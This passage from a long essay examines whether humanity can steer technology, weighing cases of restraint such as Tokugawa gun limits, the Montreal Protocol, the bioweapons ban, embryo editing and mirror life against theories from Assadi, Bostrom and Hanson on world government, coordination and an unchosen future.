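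Low birth rates are also weak evidence that nobody is in control. They are maladaptive in Hanson's sense because people who have fewer children leave fewer descendants to carry on their way of life. But many couples want small families and use contraception to achieve them. Their choices can still add up to a result that nobody intended for the country, such as too few workers to support its pensioners.

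Hanson's own complaints suggest that societies can steer some technologies. In *Staying Like Foragers*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that modern societies have greatly over-regulated nuclear technology, genetic engineering and AI. He thinks they do so because people still have a forager's fear of anything that might give someone too much power. Regulation based on such a fear can still hold a technology back.

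## What do the technologies that were held back show?

If nobody decides how technology develops, nobody should be able to turn down a useful technology for long. The best evidence that humanity still has some control is therefore restraint, a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that offers someone an advantage.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists many technologies that caution or ethics seem to have slowed, from gene drives to new recreational drugs. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at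 a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. (Nobody chose that delay, so it shows weak pressure and not control.)

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has studied a few cases closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. A farmer who avoids a pesticide for fear of poisoning people downstream counts, but one who avoids a machine for fear of losing a hand doesn't. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, then picked promising ones and estimated how much value people gave up.

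Cases found by looking for restraint can show that it happens, but not how often. Barnett and colleagues instead choose cases where restraint failed, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. A fair count would need a list of contested technologies compiled by someone who didn't yet know how each one turned out.

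Barnett and colleagues also have an explanation for the successes. They say a technology is easy to constrain when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and that prevention fails when a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. In Dafoe's theory, a society without rivals can also do as it likes. So a sceptic can ask of each case whether the advantage was small, whether there was a substitute and whether rivals were absent.

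### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous case is Japan's return from guns to swords, described by Noel Perrin, an English professor, in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of the book, Portuguese sailors brought the first firearms to Japan in 1543, and by 1575 one side in a battle could field 10,000 gunners. In Perrin's account, this change came after 1603, mainly because the samurai hated being at the mercy of quickly trained peasants. Perrin concluded that people can control technology. Watt doubted that the example of a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove this.

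Historians of Japan raise the more basic objection that the Japanese never gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence. In 1641, peasants in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 firearms, mostly for shooting animals that ate their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836.

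The shogunate did restrict gun making. According to lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, it ordered gunsmiths to move to one town in 1607, required government approval for every order, and paid the gunsmiths even when it wanted few guns. For most of the eighteenth century it alternated between ordering 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, or about 143 a year. At that rate, replacing the Kumamoto peasants' guns would have taken 15 years. Some lords evaded the rules. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai secretly set up his own gun works.

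Scholars disagree about whether these limits mattered. The historian Peter Lorge thinks peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately ended their development. Either way, Japan as a whole seems to have given up little advantage while it had no wars to fight. Better guns would have helped a lord who wanted to overthrow the shogun, but denying them to him protected the shogun's control, which isn't the same as Japan's.

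The restraint people showed in using guns is more impressive. Enomoto reports that peasants in revolt fired guns as signals but rarely at people, and that lords mostly refrained from shooting at them. Villages also decided who could keep a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because villagers thought him selfish. This system worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when more outlaws began to carry illegal guns. Japan's strict gun laws today grew instead out of the disarmament that the American-led occupation imposed after 1945.

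### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Consumers started to boycott spray cans that contained them (IGSD, *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, 2026). In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they soon tightened this to a ban, which took effect in 1996 in rich countries and in 2010 in developing ones.

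Members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly. A fund, described in WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, helps developing countries meet their obligations. Every country has ratified the treaty. Production and consumption of the chemicals it controls have fallen by over 99%, according to Connected to India's *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery*.

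The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the farmers' council with its meters, but on a global scale.

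The ozone layer responds slowly because the gases already released last for decades. In September 2026 the hole over Antarctica reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in ten years, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*. Researchers blame an unusually strong polar vortex, and say the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much of these chemicals as in 2000. They expect recovery by the 2070s. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives recovery dates of 2066 for the Antarctic and 2040 for most of the world.

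CFCs were easier to give up because there were substitutes, and because DuPont, the largest producer, stood to profit from selling those substitutes. But many of them weren't ready in 1987. Electronics firms, for instance, used a CFC to clean circuit boards and knew of no good replacement. Within about five years, many had found other cleaners or ways of soldering that needed no cleaning. The substitutes were partly a result of the treaty, because the prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to look for them.

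The first replacements, HCFCs, still damaged ozone, and the next, HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The members responded by changing the rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says they are now completing the phase-out of HCFCs while cutting back HFCs under a 2016 amendment.

### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought that such weapons were slow and unpredictable, that the United States had nuclear weapons anyway, and that germs could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. A treaty banning the development and possession of biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, but it had no inspectors.

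The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it had existed.

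The Soviet biological weapons programme was a serious failure of control, since the Biological Weapons Convention neither prevented nor detected it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives it as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. The programme also casts doubt on the idea that biological weapons offer no advantage, because Soviet leaders evidently thought they did.

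But the Soviet Union's rivals didn't follow it. For most of this time the United States had only suspicions, which might explain its restraint before 1989, but it didn't restart its programme when it learned the truth either. Although the earlier calculation about 200 governments showed that one defector among many is likely, here the defection didn't spread. Having nuclear weapons is an obvious reason for American restraint. It can't explain why most countries without them, including some with dangerous neighbours, have apparently not pursued biological weapons either.

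Nearly 190 countries now belong to the treaty. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, and the US government said in a 2024 report that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes. The ban has lasted half a century, with breaches, and nobody can say exactly how well it is working.

### Edited embryos

In 1998 the American physicist Richard Seed declared that human cloning was inevitable, because if he didn't do it someone else would (quoted in Karpf, *The myth of technological inevitability*). Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample to their view, but point out that a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that cloning has been possible for only about one generation.

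Editing the genes of embryos is a closer test because someone has done it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered to protect them from HIV. Changes made this early can pass to later generations. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the country's drug regulator from considering applications, through a clause it must renew every year.

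Countries made most of these rules separately. Grace gives the example of human genetic engineering, which countries barely pursue even though it could make them more competitive and no global treaty covers it.

So far, though, parents have given up little by going without embryo editing. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already wash his sperm to prevent him from passing it on. Couples who risk having a child with a serious genetic disease can usually screen several embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would offer more if it could safely change hundreds of genes at once, perhaps to reduce the risk of heart disease or raise intelligence, but nobody can do that yet.

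Businesses are already preparing for heritable editing. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. Its backers include the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it wouldn't try to create a baby unless it could show that the method was safe. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to use editing to prevent inherited disease. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines seemed to leave room for it, though lawyers disagree about whether the country's other laws forbid it. The restraint has lasted since 2018, but there has largely been no strong temptation to break it.

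### Mirror life

Most biological molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA twists to the right. A "mirror" bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one. Immune systems often recognise germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium as it multiplied. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and crops.

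Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They gave up the chance to create the first one and perhaps a cheap way of making mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living cell, and the group didn't ask them to stop. It asked scientists not to try to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it. At that point the restraint depended on persuasion, and there was no agreed line between acceptable work on mirror molecules and a step towards a mirror cell.

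The group thought building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they acted at the stage when, according to Collingridge, a technology is easy to stop but people know too little about it. They could do so because they understood the danger well enough from ordinary biology, which supports Croy's view that prediction comes in degrees.

A sceptic will say that holding back from mirror life is hardly restraint, since few people want something that might kill them. Grace similarly argues that people have no economic incentive to build machines that would only harm their makers, but that somebody might build one by mistake. If so, control of mirror life would mostly depend on enough people understanding the danger. That may work for researchers who want to live, but one careless or malicious laboratory could undo it. Two years is too short to show whether people will keep heeding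 the warning.

### The Amish

The Amish of North America deliberate about technology more than almost anyone else. Each church district of about 20 to 40 families agrees on its own rules and usually reviews them twice a year. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the Amish banned telephones from homes around 1910 but later allowed shared ones in small sheds by the road, which let a family call a doctor without having the telephone interrupt dinner. They don't own cars, which they fear would scatter the community, but they may pay someone else to drive them. They may also use tractor engines to power machines at the barn, but they work the fields with horses.

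If a baptised member keeps breaking the rules, other members may shun him by limiting their contact with him. Even so, roughly 85% of Amish children choose to join the church. Districts can choose the form of a technology, keep it out, or give it up after trying it, so they meet several of the standards for control that most countries fail.

The Amish can do this partly because the United States protects them. The foragers who met farmers who had guns had no such protection. The army defends the country even though the Amish refuse to fight, and courts uphold their title to their land. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from social security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14.

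The Amish have kept control over their tools, but even with a state's support they can't ignore competition altogether. Land in Lancaster County has become so expensive that most Amish families there now have to live from workshops, building or other trades instead of farming.

### Three costly refusals

AI Impacts chose three cases to investigate because the value at stake seemed very large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates:

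| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

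Each range spans a factor of ten, and AI Impacts' summary of the last case gives the figure only as "many thousands" of lives, so these numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

Nuclear power is sceptics' favourite example, because countries that refused it could burn coal or gas instead. It also shows how restraint can sustain itself. The first reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to cut costs. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which made it easier to refuse.

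Reflecting sunlight, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, might cost only $1–10 billion a year. A country that received 5% of the lowest estimated benefit would gain $50 billion a year, several times the highest estimated cost, so it could profit even if it paid for everything alone, though AI Impacts doubts that anyone could capture enough of the benefit to be truly tempted. Researchers mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when a climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents have still blocked even small outdoor experiments. But most of the benefit lies decades away, so governments haven't yet had to refuse the technology when they needed it most.

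The vaccine case is harder for a sceptic to explain. In 2020 dozens of companies and several governments were racing for a Covid vaccine. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved more than a month, but nobody did so until several vaccines had won approval by the usual route. Russia and China took other shortcuts, such as giving people vaccines before large trials had finished. Rivalry pushed them to break some rules, but apparently not the one against deliberately infecting volunteers. The firms may have had little to gain from being a month early, but that wasn't true of the governments.

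Yet it is doubtful that this was control. AI Impacts attributes the caution partly to how people blame regulators. People blame an ethics board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Each board can therefore act sensibly from its own point of view while the boards together cause a delay that few people would have chosen. A refusal can be as unplanned as the spread of the snowmobile, so holding a technology back is evidence of control only if it serves a goal the group had.

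### How well does the sceptic's reply hold up?

The sceptic's three explanations fit some of these cases much better than others:

| Case | Small advantage? | Substitute? | No rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Yes, in peacetime | Swords, for keeping order | Yes, until 1853 |
| CFCs | No | Some, but many came later | No |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | No |
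| Edited embryos | Yes, so far | Screening, for most couples | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Chemical synthesis | Nobody was close |
| Amish limits on machines | No | Partly, such as hired cars | No, but the state protects them |

Japan was at peace and closed to rivals, embryo editing offers little so far, and almost nobody wants mirror bacteria, so these cases are weak evidence about whether people can hold back a technology under pressure. The ozone treaty and the ban on biological weapons are stronger evidence because both restrained rivals who distrusted one another, and the ozone treaty did so before all the substitutes existed.

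The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because a sceptic can always say that any technology people refused must have offered only a small advantage. Before 1969, American officers spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons because they thought the advantage might be large. A real test needs an estimate of the advantage made before people decide whether to refuse the technology.

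Barnett and colleagues name nuclear weapons in advance as a test case. No conventional weapon comes close to them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later the number was nine. Sweden gave up its programme, South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, and Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but didn't. Some of these countries had American protection, which is a kind of substitute for having their own. Restraint limited how many countries had the bomb, but it did not stop the bomb from being built. In none of this section's cases did humanity as a whole give up something that offered a quick and overwhelming advantage.

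### The bicycle and the boiler

Refusing a technology is only one way to control it. Defenders of social shaping are usually more interested in how people decide what form it takes. Their best-known example is the early bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

In the 1870s the pedals of a bicycle were fixed directly to the front wheel, so a bigger wheel took the rider further. A wheel 1.5 metres across covered about 4.7 metres with each turn. Athletic young men liked these high-wheelers because they were fast and daring. Many women and older men thought them dangerous, and long skirts made them nearly impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker say there were in effect two machines, an exciting one and an unsafe one, because different groups saw different problems in the same object.

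Inventors tried many designs, including tricycles and bicycles with lower wheels. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. It then became a solution to a different problem, how to go faster. By the late 1890s nearly everyone had settled on a bicycle with two low wheels, a chain and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker conclude that no design was the best until people agreed on what a bicycle was for.

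Their evidence is also consistent with a determinist reading. A chain lets the wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals. With a ratio of a little over two to one, a 70-centimetre wheel goes as far per turn of the pedals as the old 1.5-metre wheel. Once good chains were available, racers could have the same speed without the danger of falling from such a height, and they had little reason to keep the high wheel. People's values decided which problems inventors worked on, but mechanics limited which solutions could last. Winner raised a different objection in a 1993 essay, arguing that this method studies the groups who had a say in a design, overlooks those who had none, and explains little about what the technology later did to people's lives.

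The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in books such as *Questioning Technology* (1999), focuses more on power. He argues that several designs usually meet the technical requirements, and that the choice among them reflects who has the most influence. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Boiler explosions on American rivers killed thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century, although engineers knew that thicker walls and better valves would make boilers safer. Owners resisted the cost, passengers kept buying tickets, and Congress did not impose strict rules until 1852. Later engineers learned the safer design as the normal way to build a boiler and forgot that it had been a political question. Feenberg calls such built-in decisions a "technical code".

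Feenberg uses this to answer the complaint that safety and fairness make technology less efficient. Unsafe boilers would be cheaper to build, but nobody today counts the forgone savings as a loss of efficiency. Once a society has settled what a technology must do, engineers look for the cheapest way to do it. Feenberg wants ordinary people to have more say in these decisions, and he thinks they sometimes take it for themselves. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave households a terminal called the Minitel for looking up information, and users turned it into a way of chatting with strangers.

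### Is choosing a design choosing a direction?

A design can greatly change how people live, and how people live is part of the direction of technology. Far more women could ride the low-wheeled bicycle than the high-wheeled one, and many used it to travel without a chaperone.

Other design choices leave a technology's direction almost unchanged. The ozone treaty mainly changed the chemicals inside refrigerators and air conditioners, and hundreds of millions of families have bought these machines since 1987. Safety rules may even help a technology spread. When Congress regulated steamboats, it wasn't deciding whether Americans should travel by river or by rail, and passengers who no longer feared an explosion had more reason to take a steamboat.

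*Are technologies inevitable* argues that choices can greatly influence the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds tend to appear sooner or later. If so, people have more control than Barnett and colleagues allow. Timing and sequence are part of direction, and they can matter a great deal to the people alive at the time. A country that gets a vaccine before an epidemic is much better off than one that gets the same vaccine afterwards. But early city bans on looms show that one place can delay a machine for its own people without changing when the rest of the world gets it.

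Zimmerman gives a more confident answer in his 2026 essay. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but argues that people are "*the* factor" in which inventions they develop and how far they take them, because people supply the effort and ingenuity. He writes that people who become cogs in a machine can build other cogs to replace themselves, or build a new machine. He admires a legendary Japanese swordsmith who showed restraint by making a sword that cut only leaves.

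This shows that technology needs people, which hardly anyone denies. The ten farmers also supplied all the effort and ingenuity that drained their groundwater. Zimmerman's remedies are mostly new things to build, and even his swordsmith, who chose a design, still made a sword. Zimmerman runs a venture capital firm and co-founded an AI start-up, so he has a professional interest in his conclusion, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs. Both essays encourage the reader to keep building, although Barnett and colleagues think people can't stop the machines and Zimmerman thinks people are in charge of them.

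## Could humanity gain control, and would that be good?

The ten farmers gained control of their groundwater by setting up a council. Governments have similarly gained control of a few technologies, such as CFCs, but not of the direction of technology as a whole. Assadi argues that any one of three things could let humanity choose its future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. He doesn't think history rules this out, because for most of the past nobody could enforce a decision on the whole world.

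### A world government

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a body that successfully claims the sole right to use force in some territory. A world government would have that right everywhere, so it could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage, and no rival outside its reach could profit from the ban. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi says that limiting CFCs under a world government would have been ordinary environmental regulation, which almost every country manages with some success.

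States could create such a government by consent, as the American states did in the 1780s when they replaced a weak confederation with a federal government. But today's global bodies have little power to enforce their rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't make the country stop.

The other route is conquest, which would require an enormous lead. By Assadi's rough figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%. If the United States or China, which he also puts at about 15%, made a similar gain alone, it might be able to dominate everyone else. Nuclear weapons could still prevent this. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but few governments would risk attacking it because it has nuclear weapons.

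Past trends support either forecast. The largest political units have grown from bands to empires to superpowers, yet no state has ever ruled the world. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses several theories of international relations to argue that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under a global system of institutions and norms. CWPS (2025), which favours a federal world government, says that more than a century of campaigning has brought one no closer and that international organisations have weakened in recent decades. Both could be right, since humanity could unite eventually even if it comes no closer to doing so this century. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

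### Agreements between rivals

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to prevent overfishing without relying on the police. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned the spots by drawing lots. Each day everyone moved along by one spot, so they all got a turn at the best places. Anyone who cheated would be taking another fisher's spot, and that fisher would notice. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used cases like this to show that people who share a resource can make and enforce their own rules.

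Governments find this harder, partly because they can't always see what their rivals are doing. Assadi borrows two explanations from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational leaders go to war when both sides would save lives and money by agreeing beforehand on the likely result.

One explanation is private information. Suppose two countries, East and West, dispute land worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $10 billion. If both think East has a 60% chance of winning, East expects to gain $50 billion from a war and West expects $30 billion. They would both do better by agreeing to give East $60 billion worth of the land and West the rest. But suppose each has secret weapons, so East puts its chance of winning at 80% and West puts its own at 60%. East will now refuse anything below $70 billion and West anything below $50 billion, which adds up to more than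 the land is worth.

They could solve this by revealing their weapons, but that might make the weapons useless. To prove that its missiles would survive a surprise attack, a country may have to reveal where they are. Assadi suggests that future technology could let countries reveal only the facts that matter for a deal. Airport sniffer dogs already do something like this, showing whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is inside.

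The other explanation is that countries can't bind themselves to keep their promises. If West hands over 60% of the land, East becomes stronger and may come back for the rest, so West might prefer to fight now, even if both sides agree about the odds. A company in this position would sign a contract and rely on the courts, but no court can reliably enforce a contract between great powers.

Countries could instead deposit money with a neutral party, which would confiscate it from anyone who broke the agreement. Something similar worked after the Iranian revolution of 1979, when the United States and Iran set up a tribunal to settle claims against each other and used frozen Iranian assets to pay some of them. Assadi thinks it dealt with more than 90% of the claims. But a deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than what the cheat would gain, so it wouldn't deter a government that expected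 a secret weapon to give it control of the world.

Agreement might also become easier if people wanted more similar things. Many political disputes are partly about facts, such as what a tax would do to employment, and better evidence could settle some of them. Greater wealth might help too. A person with $1,000 might risk his life to take another $1,000, but a person with $1 billion has much less reason to risk his life for a second billion. This depends on people continuing to care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, and Assadi warns that they may not.

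### A strong advantage for defence

If every country could easily protect itself, each could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where foragers could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe might move groups of galaxies too far apart for anyone to travel between them.

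Unlike the other two conditions, this one doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But people have little control over it, because it depends on which inventions turn out to be possible. Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour the attacker.

Defence also protects only what people already have. If each of the ten farms had a wall that no one could climb, the farms would still drain the same groundwater. Countries likewise share an atmosphere. If they settle space, whoever cares most about claiming new territory may end up with most of it without attacking anyone. Strong defences would also protect a country that was doing something dangerous. If one government decided to build mirror bacteria, the others could not make it stop.

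### How likely is an unchosen future?

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an unchosen, or evolutionary, future. If humanity can avoid such a future only when at least one condition holds, the probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, *given* no world government) × P(no strong defence, *given* neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The chance that the first two conditions both fail is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance that all three fail is 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. In the interview, Assadi says his own numbers give about one in ten.

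The word "given" matters because the failures may have a common cause. If distrust keeps states from forming a government, it will probably make other agreements harder to reach as well, so the second number should be higher than it would be for a world chosen at random.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If *q* is the chance of an evolutionary future when all three fail, and *r* is the chance when at least one holds, the total chance is 0.21*q* + 0.79*r*. Assadi's lower bound sets *q* at 1 and *r* at 0.

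| *q* (all three fail) | *r* (at least one holds) | Chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 11% |
| 1 | 0.25 | about 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 30% |

*r* is probably above zero, because a world government could be corrupt or incompetent, and its departments and provinces could compete with one another. Assadi accepts this, so he calls his figure a lower bound.

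But *q* may be below 1, in which case 21% is not a lower bound. Competition might produce a world that people would have accepted anyway. Competition might also stay weak for a very long time, as it has in rich countries, or people might control the few technologies that matter most through separate, modest agreements. Assadi could answer that he cares mainly about whether humanity can choose, but that changes the question, because his paper defines an evolutionary future partly by where the world ends up.

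Another difficulty is that the assumption is nearly true by definition if coordination counts as "strong" only when it is enough to prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't say how much coordination would be enough, and without knowing that, no one can estimate the chance of strong coordination.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that only a *singleton* could reliably prevent harmful evolution. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level.

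Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers. Some of these minds save effort by hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. They outcompete minds that do their own thinking, until perhaps nobody conscious is left to enjoy the wealth. In a second story, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because anyone who stops to joke, dance or see friends falls behind. He asks what people could do if competition led to either outcome, without predicting that it will.

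They could try to stop such competitors from appearing. But people change as they learn and experiment, so stopping them might require a society that never changes. Some people alive today would also gladly make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure. Bostrom prefers to change the conditions under which the competitors succeed, for instance by taxing joyless minds and subsidising those with lives worth living.

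One country couldn't safely tax joyless work on its own. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, but one has the tax and grows 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows 3%. After 200 years the second is about seven times as rich, and it may be strong enough to take what it wants. The first country might foresee this and drop the tax long before then. Selection between countries would have replaced selection within them. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could be less productive without this risk.

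Still, a country one-seventh as rich as its neighbour hasn't disappeared. If it could defend itself, it could keep its tax and its parties, so Assadi's third condition seems to be an exception to Bostrom's rule. Bostrom anticipates part of this reply. He says that even if the happier minds survived, their shrinking share of the world would be a disaster, because the others would use up resources that could have supported many more good lives.

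A singleton also needn't be a world government. Bostrom's examples include a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce. Some of the agreements Assadi has in mind might therefore count as singletons. This breadth makes Bostrom's claim easier to accept but less informative, because it comes close to the claim that a worldwide problem needs a worldwide solution. It remains an open question whether anyone could create such a solution.

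A singleton wouldn't guarantee that anyone chose the future either. *The Choice Transition* points out that a singleton might have no wishes about the long run. The essay argues that to choose the future, people would need to foresee the effects of their actions, care about distant outcomes and coordinate, and that humanity has some ability to do each of these but far too little. It also argues that people wouldn't need a single ruler, and that a liberal democracy with well-informed voters might be enough.

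### Hanson's doubts

In "Can Humanity Choose Its Future?", a 2025 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that futurists have dreamed all his life of humanity coming together to decide its fate, but he now doubts that it will. In another post there that year, he says that most possible solutions to cultural drift would give humanity little conscious control over its future.

Unlike Bostrom, who worries about too much selection, Hanson worries about too little. *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, on Overcoming Bias, describes two ways to keep a culture adaptive. "Dumb" evolution is the old competition between cultures, which Hanson thinks has grown too weak. In "managed" evolution, each culture deliberately pursues a goal that fits well enough with its survival. This requires competent institutions, and he says nobody has yet proved that any such institutions would work.

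One candidate is *futarchy*, which Hanson invented. Voters would decide how to measure success, and betting markets would predict which policies would raise that measure. Hanson sees only a small chance that futarchy could fix cultural drift. Someone would have to show that it works, persuade a large place to adopt it, and get voters to pick a measure that would fall if civilisation collapsed.

By 2026 he had nonetheless settled on deliberate steering as the most promising approach. Overcoming Bias' *The End Of Culture* rejects letting society collapse or splitting the world into isolated groups to restart the old kind of evolution, calling these options terrible or infeasible. It adds that nothing that steering would require is easy.

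Hanson mainly doubts whether people have the means to steer their future. But he would also limit which futures they could choose. Under managed evolution, people could choose how to keep their culture going, but they could not safely choose to let it fade, for instance by having very small families forever.

### Is control worth having?

Suppose the world's rulers, including kings, emperors and slaveholders, had met in 1800 with the power to refuse any technology. They might have banned the cotton mill to prevent riots, and perhaps the railway because it let the poor travel. Almost everyone alive today is richer, healthier and better educated than nearly all their ancestors, partly because of changes that nobody chose as a whole. Those changes also produced nuclear weapons and a warming climate.

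Assadi leaves open whether an unchosen future would be good. In the interview, he describes Hanson as very optimistic about it and the blogger Scott Alexander as very pessimistic. He suggests looking at how good life on Earth has been so far, since evolution shaped nearly all of it without a plan. The answer also depends on what makes a life good. If a good life means getting what you want, there is some reason for hope, because evolution tends to produce creatures that want things they can often get. But a good life may require things like music or friendship, which evolution wouldn't necessarily preserve. Assadi guesses that an unchosen future would be better than nothing but could fall far short of the best possible future.

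Few people should think that whatever wins a competition must be good. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have been fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

A power strong enough to prevent such outcomes could also oppress people permanently. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state might last much longer than earlier ones. Soviet leaders could see that life was better elsewhere, which is partly why their system ended. The rulers of a world state would have no better-run neighbour to learn from or fall behind. Bostrom shares this worry and says that whether to work towards a singleton now is a separate question from whether only a singleton could control evolution.

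Even a well-meaning world government could make a terrible mistake. Suppose the best available evidence about a new crop is misleading, so any government that studies it has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. A single world government would then have a 10% chance of planting it everywhere. If ten governments judge it independently, the chance that they all approve it is one in ten billion, so some country will almost certainly have safe fields. Real governments copy one another, so the difference would be smaller. But ten governments are no better than one if a single mistake can hurt everyone, as it could with mirror bacteria.

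Control over the distant future also raises the question of what people owe their descendants. *The Choice Transition* quotes C. S. Lewis, who feared that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone who lived later would be weaker. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith feels this discomfort but also sees a reason for control. If people's values will drift, without any good argument for the change, until the future contains nothing we care about, caring about the future seems to mean trying to prevent that.

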